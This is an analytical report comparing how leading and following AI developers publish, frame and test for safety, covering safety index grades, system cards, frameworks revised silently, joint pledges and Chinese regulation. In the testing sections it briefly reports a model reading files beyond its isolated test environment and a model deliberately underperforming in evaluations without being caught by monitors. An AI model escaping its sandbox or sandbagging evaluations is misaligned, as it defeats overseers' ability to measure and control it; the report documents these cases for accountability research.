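Between December and July, the leaders' average barely changed, from 2.35 to 2.32, while the average for the five followers graded in both editions fell from 1.08 to 0.84. This widened the gap from about 1.3 points to about 1.5. Including Mistral, which the panel had not graded before, makes the July gap about 1.6. The Future of Life Institute wrote in its full December report that it saw promising signs that the next tier might narrow the gap. Only Meta did, rising from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

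Some of this movement is probably noise. DeepSeek's score rose from 0.37 to 1.02 and then fell to 0.47 within a year, and its practices are unlikely to have improved and worsened that quickly. The four followers graded in all three editions averaged 0.82, 1.10 and 0.83, so December 2025 looks like the outlier. The panel also changed, with two of December's eight reviewers leaving and one new reviewer joining. Almost all of the followers' decline came in risk assessment, governance and information sharing, where reviewers often had to decide how to grade a lack of disclosure. The followers' average grades for current harms hardly changed, and those for safety frameworks rose slightly.

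The leaders' scores have risen somewhat since July 2025, mostly because of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, while the followers' scores as a group are about the same.

### How far to trust the grades

In both of the last two editions, the five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. xAI answered in December but not in 2026, Meta did the reverse, and Meta replaced xAI in the top five. Answering is one of the ten indicators for information sharing. If reviewers weighted those ten equally, answering could add at most 0.07 to a company's overall score, far less than Meta gained or xAI lost. But the answers also supply evidence for other indicators, which may affect scores more. Meta also had other reasons to rise, since it published a fuller safety framework and a long safety report on Muse Spark between the two editions.

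Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, takes participation as a sign that companies care, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. Participation may also depend on whether a company has staff to fill in questionnaires.

The panel applied the same standards regardless of how capable a company's models are, so the Index does little to weaken the argument that testing should be proportionate to capability. That argument is strongest for DeepSeek, which had no model among the ten most capable when the institute chose its companies in April 2026. It is weaker for Z.ai, whose models have been only a few months behind the leaders' in hacking ability. The Index also omits some important followers, including Moonshot, which makes Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Amazon, which makes Ergo.

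Each reviewer decided how much weight to give the indicators within a domain. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether a D is a consensus or an average of a C and an F. Reviewers sometimes interpreted the same evidence differently. For example, some found almost nothing to evaluate in the governance of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there. Differences of a few hundredths of a point aren't meaningful, and a difference of a quarter of a point may not mean much.

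The institute is also not neutral. A summary of the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), describes the aim as "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards". Axios notes that the institute has long pushed for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several panel members share its concerns. A worried panel probably marks every company down, but it has less obvious reason to favour the leaders, and this panel accuses them of weakening their promises to pause.

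The graders might, however, favour companies that talk about risk the way they do. One indicator records whether executives publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks, so Mistral, which plays down such risks, loses marks for an opinion as well as for its conduct. A related indicator records support for an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. This helped Z.ai, a follower, whose chief executive was the only head of a graded company to have signed.

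Mistral told Axios that the method penalizes open-weight developers, whose customers decide how to adapt a model and which safety controls to add. One indicator does penalize them, because it covers whether a company prevents users from training the safeguards out of its model. Another favors them by giving some credit for letting customers run a powerful model privately. Neither indicator could account for most of Mistral's score. The company has published no safety framework, its documents mention no dangerous-capability evaluations for Mistral Large 3, and the model refused far fewer AIR-Bench requests than the open-weight models from Z.ai and DeepSeek.

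The institute tried to be fair to Chinese companies, which are guided more by regulation than by voluntary public promises. Its staff gave reviewers a summary of the relevant Chinese laws and standards for each domain, and one of the seven reviewers, Yi Zeng, is the founding dean of an AI safety institute in Beijing. These steps helped where Chinese law has specific requirements, such as labels on AI-generated content, but did little for risk assessment, because no binding national rule in China explicitly covers severe risks from frontier models. A few indicators still fit Chinese companies poorly, including one for filing reports under a scheme run by the G7, a group of wealthy democracies.

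The allowance seems to have raised Chinese grades overall. The Future of Life Institute writes that the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek largely reflect China's regulatory environment rather than the companies' own safety leadership. With the allowance, the three average 0.74, almost the same as the 0.77 average for Meta, xAI and Mistral.

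## What companies publish about safety

Many of the F grades in the AI Safety Index reflected how little the companies had published for reviewers to read. Outsiders can check what a company publishes more easily than how it tests, because they can see whether a document exists. Companies publish test results for particular models, frameworks that cover all their models, and promises they make jointly with competitors. Most followers have published less of this material than the leaders. But the most cited figure is a poor measure of the gap, and several Chinese companies took new steps in late 2026.

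### Test results from Chinese developers

The figure comes from SemiAnalysis, a Californian technology research firm. In October 2026 it reported how often nine leading Chinese developers had published safety-test results: Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun, Tencent and Z.ai. Its researchers reviewed 857 models that these companies had released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. China Economic Review, summarizing a Reuters report, gives these totals:

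| What SemiAnalysis found | Releases | Share of 857 |
|---|---|---|
| A published safety result for the specific model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Such a result by the day of launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure | 813 | 94.9% |

The nine are among the 31. The other 13 releases apparently came with some safety information but no result that anyone could match to the model.

The 3.6% is hard to interpret because most of the 857 releases probably didn't need a safety report. The companies averaged about 95 releases each, or one every three weeks for almost six years, and no company builds a new flagship that often. Most of the releases must be small models, specialized models or variants of earlier ones, and many are too old to have been dangerous. Neither a language model from 2021 nor a small translation model from 2026 could guide someone through making a pathogen.

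The number of published results is more informative than the percentage, which depends on how many models deserved a safety report. If each of the nine companies had released only five such models, and all 31 results were for those 45 models, a respectable 69% would have a published result, but only 20% would have had one by launch. With ten such models per company, the shares would be 34% and 10%. In almost six years, the nine companies launched nine models with safety results, an average of one each. Late publication matters most for open-weight models, because the developer can't withdraw them if a result is alarming.

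SemiAnalysis counted only Chinese companies, so its figures can't show that Chinese companies publish less than Western ones. Google and OpenAI also release small and specialized models, and counting all of them would lower the leaders' rates too. Other broad counts also tend to be low. According to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, a review of thirty leading AI agents, most of them built in the United States and China, found agent-specific system cards for only four.

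The result also depends on what researchers accept as disclosure. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined 100 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers publish open models, and found that about 65 covered safety evaluation, though often superficially. SemiAnalysis was stricter and looked for a result for a particular model. A developer that writes only "we tested this model for safety" would do well in *AI Transparency Atlas* but badly with SemiAnalysis.

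### The newest flagships

SemiAnalysis stopped counting on 15 September, just before disclosure practices began to change. Tencent (2026) announced its Hy4 model on 4 November and planned to publish the weights and system cards within days. The card is 81 pages long. According to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026), it made Tencent the first major Chinese AI company to include independent evaluations of frontier risks in such a document. By SemiAnalysis's strictest measure, Hy4 might still count as a launch without results, because the card followed the announcement. That seems too harsh if the card was out by the time anyone could download the model, and leading laboratories have published cards late too.

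DeepSeek commissioned an outside organization, Concordia AI, to test its model and write the report. *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* was published on 26 November 2026. Concordia AI designed the tests, ran them and interpreted the results. DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings, and the two agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the outcome. In December 2025, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute had complained that companies' outside testers were not truly independent. These terms address part of that complaint, but DeepSeek still chose and paid its assessor.

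The report also came late. DeepSeek usually names versions after their dates, so "0813" probably means 13 August, more than three months before the report appeared. Anyone deciding in September whether to use that version would not have had the report.

Thorbecke lists precautions taken by three other companies, but these aren't published evidence. Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, Z.ai carried out security reviews before releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 in stages, and Alibaba added new guardrails to its latest flagship and kept a more powerful version closed. Such measures could protect people better than a long report would. If Moonshot did make its model worse at hacking, everyone who downloads it gets the weaker version until somebody trains the skill back in. But an outsider can't tell from the announcement how large the reduction was or how Moonshot measured it.

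GLM-5.3 shows how little public evidence there can be even when a company appears to have acted carefully. Tse and colleagues describe its release as an example of good practice. They report that vetted security partners evaluated the model in controlled settings, wider access followed, and Z.ai published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Their source is a statement that Z.ai posted on X. The statement is probably accurate, and releasing the model in stages is a real improvement on publishing everything at once, but readers cannot judge from the statement whether the evaluations were any good.

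Thorbecke, a Bloomberg columnist who calls herself a sceptic, thinks Chinese companies are taking safety more seriously but doubts that the recent changes will be enough. She attributes the changes to debates abroad about AI risk and growing pressure from Chinese officials. One season of better releases doesn't show that the improvement will last, and DeepSeek's grades in the AI Safety Index had already risen and fallen within a single year. But Tencent's card makes it harder for other rich Chinese companies to argue that publishing one is impractical.

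### What a good system card contains

Companies that publish system cards can disclose very different amounts. Mamirov and colleagues compared the documents for five 2025 models. OpenAI's material on GPT-5 had the most extensive safety evaluations, including adversarial testing by several outside organizations, assessments of biological risk, cybersecurity tests and checks for deception. Anthropic's material on Claude 4.5 was the most detailed about how the model behaves as part of a system. It covered the risks of letting the model act on its own, trials in simulated computer networks, studies of the model's internal workings, and whether the model cheats to score well in training.

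The followers' documents covered fewer topics than the leading laboratories' did. xAI's documentation for Grok 4.1 focused on which requests the model refuses, how well it withstands attacks, and its dual-use risks. Meta's documentation for Llama 4 discussed critical risks and safeguards, but also emphasized the model's environmental footprint. Both companies published some evidence about severe risks, which is more than the AI Safety Index reviewers could find from Mistral.

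Detailed safety disclosures are useful mainly because they let outsiders see what is missing. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records that Anthropic ran its final tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the same version it released. It also lists long virology tasks that Anthropic developed with SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, and the danger thresholds that the tests addressed, but notes that Anthropic did no testing for chemical risks. Critics can object to that gap only because Anthropic disclosed enough to reveal it. A developer that publishes a single reassuring paragraph is much harder to criticize, which gives companies a reason to publish less.

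Mamirov and colleagues also scored documentation for 50 models. Their software searched the web for information on each topic, and three language models voted on whether the topic was covered in detail, only mentioned or absent. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic each scored about 80%, while most developers scored below 60%. On this evidence, at least one follower documents its models about as fully as a leader does.

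That conclusion conflicts with the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile. In its 2025 edition, xAI tied for last with 14 points out of 100. IBM came first with 95, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in the middle. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40, although the researchers had changed some of their questions and added new companies. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) cites the index as evidence that developers became less transparent after an initial improvement.

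xAI can come out near the top of one list and at the bottom of the other because the two measure different things. The Stanford index covers training data, computing power and how people use a model after release, along with its risks. Mamirov and colleagues give 45 of their 100 points to safety evaluations and critical risks, and award them for the presence of information rather than for the quality of the tests. Neither score says much about catastrophe in particular. In the scheme that favours xAI, weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks account for only ten points between them, so a company could publish nothing on either and still score 90. IBM's first place has the opposite limitation, since a company can be admirably open about models that are too weak to be dangerous.

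Open-weight models need a different kind of model card, because test results for the released version hold only until somebody modifies it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) identifies several precautions that still matter after release. Developers can remove dangerous material from the training data, train the model to resist tampering, and test what it can do after tampering. They can also release the model in stages and find ways to trace modified copies.

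A useful card would tell readers which of these a developer tried and how well they worked. Casper and colleagues complain that cards often omit basic facts, such as how much training data the developer filtered out and how much computing power it used to do so. These details matter for research as well as accountability. Filtering greatly reduced some models' knowledge of dangerous biology, but one attempt on OpenAI's gpt-oss was ineffective, and researchers find it hard to work out why without these details. OpenAI is a leading laboratory, so poor information about open-weight models isn't only a problem among followers.

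### Who has a safety framework

A safety framework written in advance makes it harder for a company to change what it counts as dangerous once a launch is close. Twelve companies published frameworks after a summit on AI safety in Seoul in May 2024. Five of them are among the nine companies in the AI Safety Index: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Amazon, which is not in the Index, also published one. The other four companies in the Index (Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral) did not publish one of their own. Openness by itself doesn't explain why only some of the followers published frameworks, since Amazon and Meta have both released open-weight models.

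In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined how much the companies promise in the twelve documents. The researchers, who work at SaferAI or did at the time, drew up 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. For each company and criterion, they recorded a score, the passages that supported it, their reasoning and a suggested improvement. The criteria cover four stages: finding risks, measuring them against a limit, reducing them, and making someone responsible for the whole process.

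Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion:

| Part of the framework | Median | Copying the best practice on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility and oversight | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
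| Finding risks | 16% | 47% |
| Measuring risks | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Anthropic's framework was nearly twice as complete as the median by this measure, but 20 points short of what companies had already shown to be possible. A company without a framework would presumably score zero, so the gap between no framework and a median one is about as large as the gap between the median and Anthropic's.

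The low scores partly reflect the demanding standard set by aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their methods. But some of the gaps are basic. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, and most relied on unmeasurable terms such as "severe". Most scored near zero on plans for discovering dangers they hadn't thought of. Seven of the twelve said nothing that earned credit for internal audits. Only Anthropic described in any detail a senior role similar to a chief risk officer.

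Much of the wording also leaves companies free to do as they like. A company that writes that it "may consider" pausing development keeps its word whether or not it pauses. Several developers measure their risks relative to those of competitors, which Stelling and colleagues think could lower standards across the industry. Followers can therefore influence leaders' standards regardless of how dangerous their own models are. Once a follower releases a poorly protected model, a leader can argue that a similar release would add little risk, and its framework may allow it to relax its safeguards.

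Publishing a framework is therefore modest evidence of care, and a high score mainly reflects what the framework says. Stelling and colleagues checked whether commitments were present, not how good they were or whether the company had kept them. Their standard also builds on an earlier proposal from their organization. The AI Safety Index used SaferAI's scheme in grading frameworks, so its ranking of Anthropic first adds little independent support to SaferAI's same finding.

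### Frameworks that change without notice

Companies can rewrite their frameworks at any time, which limits what even a strong framework can guarantee. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected 43 versions of the twelve companies' frameworks, including some that had replaced earlier files under the same version label. He compared successive versions to see whether someone who read only the company's own account of a revision would learn what had changed.

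Zhu calls a change material if it alters what a commitment requires, for example by replacing "must" with "may" or dropping an item from a list of risks the company had promised to test. He sorts these changes into three groups. The company may announce a change and its direction, mention the subject without explaining what happened to the commitment, or leave the change out altogether. The share of silent changes depends on how he treats the vague middle group:

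- strict rate = (omitted changes + vaguely mentioned changes) ÷ all material changes
- lenient rate = omitted changes ÷ all material changes

Companies clearly announced 36% of the material changes, mentioned 34% vaguely, and left out the other 30%. The strict rate of 64% counts vague mentions as undisclosed, while the lenient rate of 30% does not.

Three quarters of the changes that Zhu traced weakened or removed a commitment. Companies were also less open about these changes. By the strict measure, 70% of weakened commitments changed silently, compared with 52% of strengthened ones. Carelessness alone seems an unlikely explanation. People writing an announcement may overlook smaller changes, but Zhu points out that this would lead to haphazard omissions, not more omissions of weakened commitments, and the pattern appeared in seven of the eight revisions where he could compare the two. This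 doesn't prove that anyone set out to hide the changes, and some weaker commitments may have been sensible corrections.

The companies differ greatly in how they document revisions. Anthropic has published a marked-up copy showing every textual change for each of its last five revisions. Zhu checked one in full and found that it marked all five material changes. A reader who relied only on Anthropic's written summaries would have missed or misunderstood two of them. xAI has published no account of any of its four revisions, so a reader has to compare the old and new texts line by line.

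Anthropic's practice is also imperfect. It published a list of changes covering four versions of a separate document about legal compliance but withdrew the three earlier texts, so nobody can check the list against them. Across all the companies, Zhu found nine cases in which a developer replaced a file with different text without changing its version label or address.

A system built on Claude, Anthropic's own model, did the first round of coding, and other runs of the same model provided the main checks. Zhu reviewed about a third of the 710 entries himself, but no second person coded them independently. This leaves some doubt about the exact percentages but hardly affects the contrast between Anthropic and xAI, since anyone can check whether a company published a marked-up copy.

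Zhu's findings count both for and against the leaders in a comparison with followers. Leaders have more commitments that outsiders can examine, and therefore more that they can weaken. DeepSeek deserves no credit for never weakening its framework, since it has never had one. But a leader's promise from 2024 isn't good evidence of its policy in 2026.

### Joint promises and who kept them

Companies have also made joint commitments, usually hosted by a government or industry body. At the 2024 Seoul summit, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. They agreed to publish a framework for severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The Chinese industry alliance's commitments came in December 2024, and the EU opened its code of practice for general-purpose AI for signature in summer 2025.

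| Company | Seoul commitments | Chinese alliance's commitments | EU code, by August 2025 | Published its own framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | – | Signed | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Signed | – | Signed | Yes |
| OpenAI | Signed | – | Signed | Yes |
| Amazon | Signed | – | Signed | Yes |
| Meta | Signed | – | Refused | Yes |
| xAI | Signed | – | Safety chapter only | Yes |
| Mistral | Signed | – | Signed | No |
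| Z.ai | Signed | Signed | – | No |
| Alibaba | – | Signed | – | No |
| DeepSeek | – | Signed | – | No |

All three leaders produced the framework they had promised in Seoul. Of the five followers in the table that made the same promise, Amazon, Meta and xAI produced one, though xAI had only a draft by the deadline, and Mistral and Z.ai did not. Alibaba and DeepSeek never made the promise, so their lack of a framework shows that they are less open, but not that they broke a commitment.

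Mistral's position is less clear than the table suggests. The EU code requires developers of the most capable models to have a safety framework and give it to the AI Office, a European Commission body. If Mistral's models fall under that requirement, the office may hold a framework that the public has never seen. That would provide some protection, but outsiders couldn't use it to compare Mistral with other developers.

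It is harder to tell whether Chinese companies have kept the alliance's commitments, which include a promise of greater transparency. Nine launches with safety results in almost six years is a poor record by that standard, but most of those years came before the promise, and the totals don't show how often companies published results in 2025 and 2026. A fair test would compare important models released since December 2024 with the same companies' earlier ones.

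Some companies also take part in a voluntary scheme, which began with the G7, for reporting how they manage risk. The OECD (2025), an organization of mostly wealthy countries, analysed responses from participants including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Salesforce and Fujitsu. It found that larger technology companies tended to have more advanced practices, especially for risks to society as a whole. This fits the argument that small safety teams hold some followers back. But the companies described their own practices, and large ones can afford more people to write the answers.

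### The framework that Z.ai helped write

In November 2026, 21 months after the Seoul deadline, Z.ai and Concordia AI published a framework for open-weight models that could look like the document Z.ai had promised. It is serious, and in some respects it covers open weights more thoroughly than a framework written for a closed model could.

Tse and colleagues argue that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because nobody controls where people run it, many more kinds of attacker can get hold of it, and a skilled team can draw out abilities that ordinary users would never see. They say a developer should weigh these risks against society's ability to cope, for example through better cybersecurity or checks on orders for synthetic DNA. Before release, the developer should also try to remove the model's safeguards itself and measure what the resulting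 model can do.

The developer then places the model in one of three zones. A green model can be released with open weights. A yellow model needs a restricted or gradual release, perhaps starting with approved researchers. If a model crosses a red line, the developer suspends or postpones the release. Tse and colleagues also want system cards to disclose whether safety monitoring covers a model's internal reasoning or only its final answers, since harmful intentions might appear only in the reasoning.

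None of this binds Z.ai. Tse and colleagues write about what developers in general "should" do and invite others to build on their work. They do not say that Z.ai will follow the method. They also do not place any of its models in a zone or name anyone at the company who would make that decision. Three of the eight contributors work at Z.ai and the other five at Concordia AI. The document is best read as guidance that Z.ai helped write and has publicly associated itself with.

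The guidance leaves developers considerable discretion. It gives no formula for weighing a model's dangers against society's defences, so two developers could reasonably put the same model in different zones. It takes its red lines from an earlier framework by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI. Its detailed list of risks omits loss of control, because its contributors found no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes that danger worse than a closed release does. That is defensible in a document about openness, but a company's own framework would still need to cover loss of control, since a model can escape its developer's control before anyone has decided whether to publish it.

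The gradual release of GLM-5.3 suggests that Z.ai is willing to act on some of this advice. It could remove most of the doubt with a short statement that it will apply the method to its next flagship model and publish the zone, the test results and the name of the person who approved the release. Stelling and colleagues note that under Californian law, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but Z.ai has not promised to follow any of the recommendations in this one.

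## What is tested before release, and by whom

By June 2026, three of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index (DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral) had published no evidence that they tested their flagship models for dangerous capabilities before release. Z.ai said it had run safety tests but gave no results. Meta and xAI did publish results, and Meta's tests covered nearly as many dangers as those of the leading laboratories, even though it trails the frontier.

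### One leader's tests, step by step

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which came out on 1 September, gives a detailed account of how a leading laboratory tests its models. The two products are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, which blocks risky requests in biology and hacking. Mythos 5.1 blocks fewer of them, and only vetted people and organizations can use it directly.

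Anthropic tests its models for dangers that it listed in advance. It has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one, CB-1, if it could significantly help someone with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a known weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It crosses the higher one, CB-2, if a well-funded team could use it in place of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon. Two more thresholds concern autonomy. One covers models that people trust with sensitive systems and that could secretly act against them. The other covers models that could automate or dramatically speed up research in fields such as weapons development or AI itself. Anthropic also tests hacking ability, which these thresholds don't cover.

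Most of the people who probed the model's knowledge of biology and chemistry used an earlier "helpful-only" version without safeguards, because refusals would hide that knowledge. This version was an imperfect substitute for the final model because it still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of tasks, and Anthropic suspects that it reasoned somewhat worse.

Automated tests come with marks that Anthropic set beforehand for notable ability:

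| Test | Result for Mythos 5.1 | Mark for notable ability |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | 0.81 and 0.87 | Above 0.80 |
| Virology questions with images | 0.58 | 0.221, the experts' average |
| Designing DNA that gets past the screening of synthesis companies | Met all criteria for 1 virus in 10 | All criteria for all 10 |
| Predicting and designing RNA sequences | Above the 75th percentile of 57 specialists | 75th percentile |

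The model passed three of the four marks, but Anthropic considers such tests insufficient by themselves and also has experts assess the model. Specialists in biology, chemistry and biosecurity tried to plan catastrophic attacks with the model's help, then rated that help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (insights that few experts in the world could supply). The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. Two chemists found it about as useful as a knowledgeable specialist, and a third chemist gave it 0. Reviewers also found quantities that were wrong by orders of magnitude and doses that turned out to be guesses, mistakes that a novice would probably miss.

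In a separate exercise, five teams of biologists and experts in using AI models planned a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two teams had plant specialists and three did not. Graders could not reliably tell the two groups' plans apart, which suggests that the model made up for much of the missing expertise. But there were only five teams, and none worked without the model for comparison.

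Anthropic no longer runs many of its older automated tests of AI research ability, because recent models have beaten the best human scores on them. It now asks whether the model could replace its researchers, judging from their daily work with it, and whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of its progress. It answered no to both. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed many of the measurements from the public version of its risk report.

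Anthropic ran most of the tests itself. Outside organizations such as SecureBio helped design some of the biology tests, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, separately assessed the risk from automated research. One outside tester saw the model exploit a flaw in its isolated test environment to read files beyond it. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity and disclosed it.

The last step is the release decision. Anthropic could not tell for certain whether the model crossed CB-1, so it assumed it did and applied the matching protections: real-time filters, limits on who can get exemptions, rewards for reporting jailbreaks, and security against weight theft. It concluded that the model did not cross CB-2, mainly because experts found its ideas unoriginal and its strategic judgement poor. It still restricted biology research more tightly than it had for weaker models. It also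 raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in hacking tests, and went ahead with the release.

The results inform the release decision, but no score in the table would have stopped the release. The same company also sets the thresholds, runs most of the tests and interprets the results. Similarly, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra broadly even though it rated the model "Critical" for hacking, a level that none of its earlier models had reached (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI's *Safety Overview* describes extra monitoring for misaligned behaviour whenever customers' copies of the model use tools. It also reports that when researchers pushed Astra to evade their monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being caught.

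### What the followers report

For its 2026 Index, the Future of Life Institute compiled evidence sheets on how each company tested its flagship model. In the table below, "results" means the company published findings, though not necessarily thorough ones, and "stated" means it mentioned tests without giving findings.

| Developer and model | Biology and chemistry | Hacking | AI research | Deception and misalignment | Outside testers before release |
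|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Results | Results | Results | Results | 1 named |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Results | Results | Results | Results | 5 named |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Results | Results | Results | Results | 3 named |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Results | Results | Results | Results | 8 named |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Results | Results | No evidence | Results | None named |
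| Z.ai, GLM-5 | Stated | Capability score only | No evidence | No evidence | None commissioned |
| DeepSeek, V4 | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3.5 Max | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence |
| Mistral, Mistral Large 3 | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence |

Meta is the clearest example of a follower that tests its models before release. It used a helpful-only version of Muse Spark in its chemical and biological tests, and in one hacking test it gave the model up to 30 attempts at each challenge, since an attacker would not give up after the first failure. Meta found that without safeguards, Muse Spark reached its "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological weapons. It then judged that its safeguards lowered the remaining risk to "moderate or lower", which its framework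 allows, and released the model. Outsiders may doubt that judgement, but Meta did disclose the danger it found.

xAI's testing is thinner. It removed the safeguards from Grok 4.1 to measure dangerous knowledge, and it published scores on virology, laboratory methods, chemistry and hacking. But it did not assign the model a risk level, and it reported nothing on AI research. Its scores for deception and manipulation had got worse, and it released the model anyway. A reviewer for the Index found no procedure at xAI that would turn a bad result into a decision about release.

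Z.ai confirmed that the version of GLM-5 it released was the one it had tested last, but gave no details of the safety tests. It published a score of 43.2% on CyberGym, which measures whether a model can find vulnerabilities in real open-source software. Anthropic uses the same test to assess danger, but Z.ai presented its score as evidence of ability and, as far as its report shows, did not consider what the result meant for safety. Other developers that publish hacking scores to attract customers could use them for a basic risk assessment with little extra effort.

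Moonshot is not in the Index. It announced that it had reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and it presumably measured that ability before and after, because it could not otherwise have known that the reduction worked. Like some other companies, it did not document its tests.

A year earlier, the gap had been wider. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute found no dangerous-capability tests for xAI's Grok 3, DeepSeek's R1 or Z.ai's GLM-4. Meta said it had tested Llama 4 for biological, chemical and hacking risks but published no figures. R1's 22-page technical report had nothing on safety evaluations, while Anthropic's system card for Claude 4 had 36 pages on severe risks alone. The version of the R1 paper that *Nature* published that September did include safety tests, but DeepSeek had released the weights eight months earlier.

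Meta and xAI have since begun to publish results. Test results for DeepSeek's models still come out late, as Concordia AI's assessment of V4 Pro did. Mistral's lack of published results is the hardest to explain by circumstances, because the company has neither Meta's record of disclosure nor a Chinese company's different legal duties.

### What Chinese rules require before release

Chinese law requires companies to assess models before release, although mostly for risks other than those in the table, so a blank there doesn't mean that a Chinese company did no testing. According to the Future of Life Institute, national measures on generative AI from 2023 require providers to file their algorithms with the authorities and assess the security of their services before launch. The institute also lists national rules that require companies to label AI-generated content, keep records of where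 training data came from, and make models refuse certain requests.

Penalties for breaching these duties include fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover, removal from app stores and, in criminal cases, prison. Compliance is widespread. *Abandoned?*, an issue of the political scientist Jeff Ding's newsletter ChinAI, cites an analysis of 3,739 generative AI tools in the official registry in 2025.

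A technical standard, the *Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Services*, sets out the details of the assessment. It is formally voluntary, but regulators use it to judge whether a company has met its binding duties. Companies also watch drafts closely for signs of what the next binding rules may contain.

No binding national rule or adopted standard explicitly covers severe risks from the most capable models, and the documents that do cover them have little or no legal force:

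- A draft standard from Shanghai lists biological and chemical weapons, malicious software, deception, self-replication and self-improvement among the dangers of large models. Its more specific testing requirement covers only cyberattacks, including malicious code, phishing and the exploitation of vulnerabilities.
- The *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a national guidance document, draws attention to knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It also calls on developers to test regularly whether their models could escape human control. Nobody can punish a company for ignoring it.
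- A Shenzhen regulation from 2022 is binding and requires assessments of high-risk applications in advance, but it doesn't specify which risks to assess. It also doesn't apply to the models of Z.ai in Beijing or of DeepSeek and Alibaba in Zhejiang.

Zhang Linghan, a Chinese law professor who directs an institute of AI governance, gives a similar account in an interview that Ding summarizes in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Zhang says Chinese rules for frontier AI don't require regular red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. The rules depend mainly on researchers behaving ethically and reporting problems to the government in time.

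Complying with the Chinese rules is therefore weak evidence that a company has tested for catastrophic risks. But companies already need staff and procedures for assessments before launch, which makes it harder to excuse not testing for these risks. The rules may also miss some releases, because they put duties and penalties on companies that provide a service, and it isn't clear how far they apply to weights that people abroad download and run themselves.

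### Tests by Chinese state institutes

Government-affiliated researchers in China also test models. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank, has run safety evaluations with an industry alliance since April 2024. The first round included two topics related to loss of control: whether a model sought power and whether it was hostile to humanity. In late 2024 CAICT tested seven language models and nine models that also handle images against attacks such as prompt injection, which hides instructions for a model in the material it reads. It did not publish which company got which score.

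In its first update of 2025, CAICT reported only on hallucinations, and Ding concluded that the programme was shrinking. He later corrected this in ChinAI, having missed a set of detailed tests of models that write code. In July 2025 CAICT rated fifteen models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai:

| CAICT's rating | Models |
|---|---|
| Controllable risk | 1 |
| Low risk | 3 |
| Medium risk | 9 |
| High risk | 2 |

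Eleven of the fifteen thus got a medium or high rating. These results show that Chinese officials have access to unfavourable evidence and that the programme wasn't set up to flatter leading Chinese companies. But CAICT anonymizes most of its published results, so customers can't use them to avoid the worst models, and developers face little public pressure to improve. Anonymity also makes the findings hard to interpret. CAICT reported that harmful answers from one unnamed Chinese model rose by 200% under attack. Without the starting rate, readers can't tell whether they rose from 1% to 3% or from 20% to 60%.

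For its 2026 round of tests, CAICT invited companies to register, planned testing for June and July, and promised to publish results and issue certificates. The products tested include coding models, AI agents and smartphones. Registration is voluntary, so the least careful companies can stay away unless customers or officials begin to expect a certificate. Government institutes in the United States and Britain also test Chinese models, but mostly after anyone can download them.

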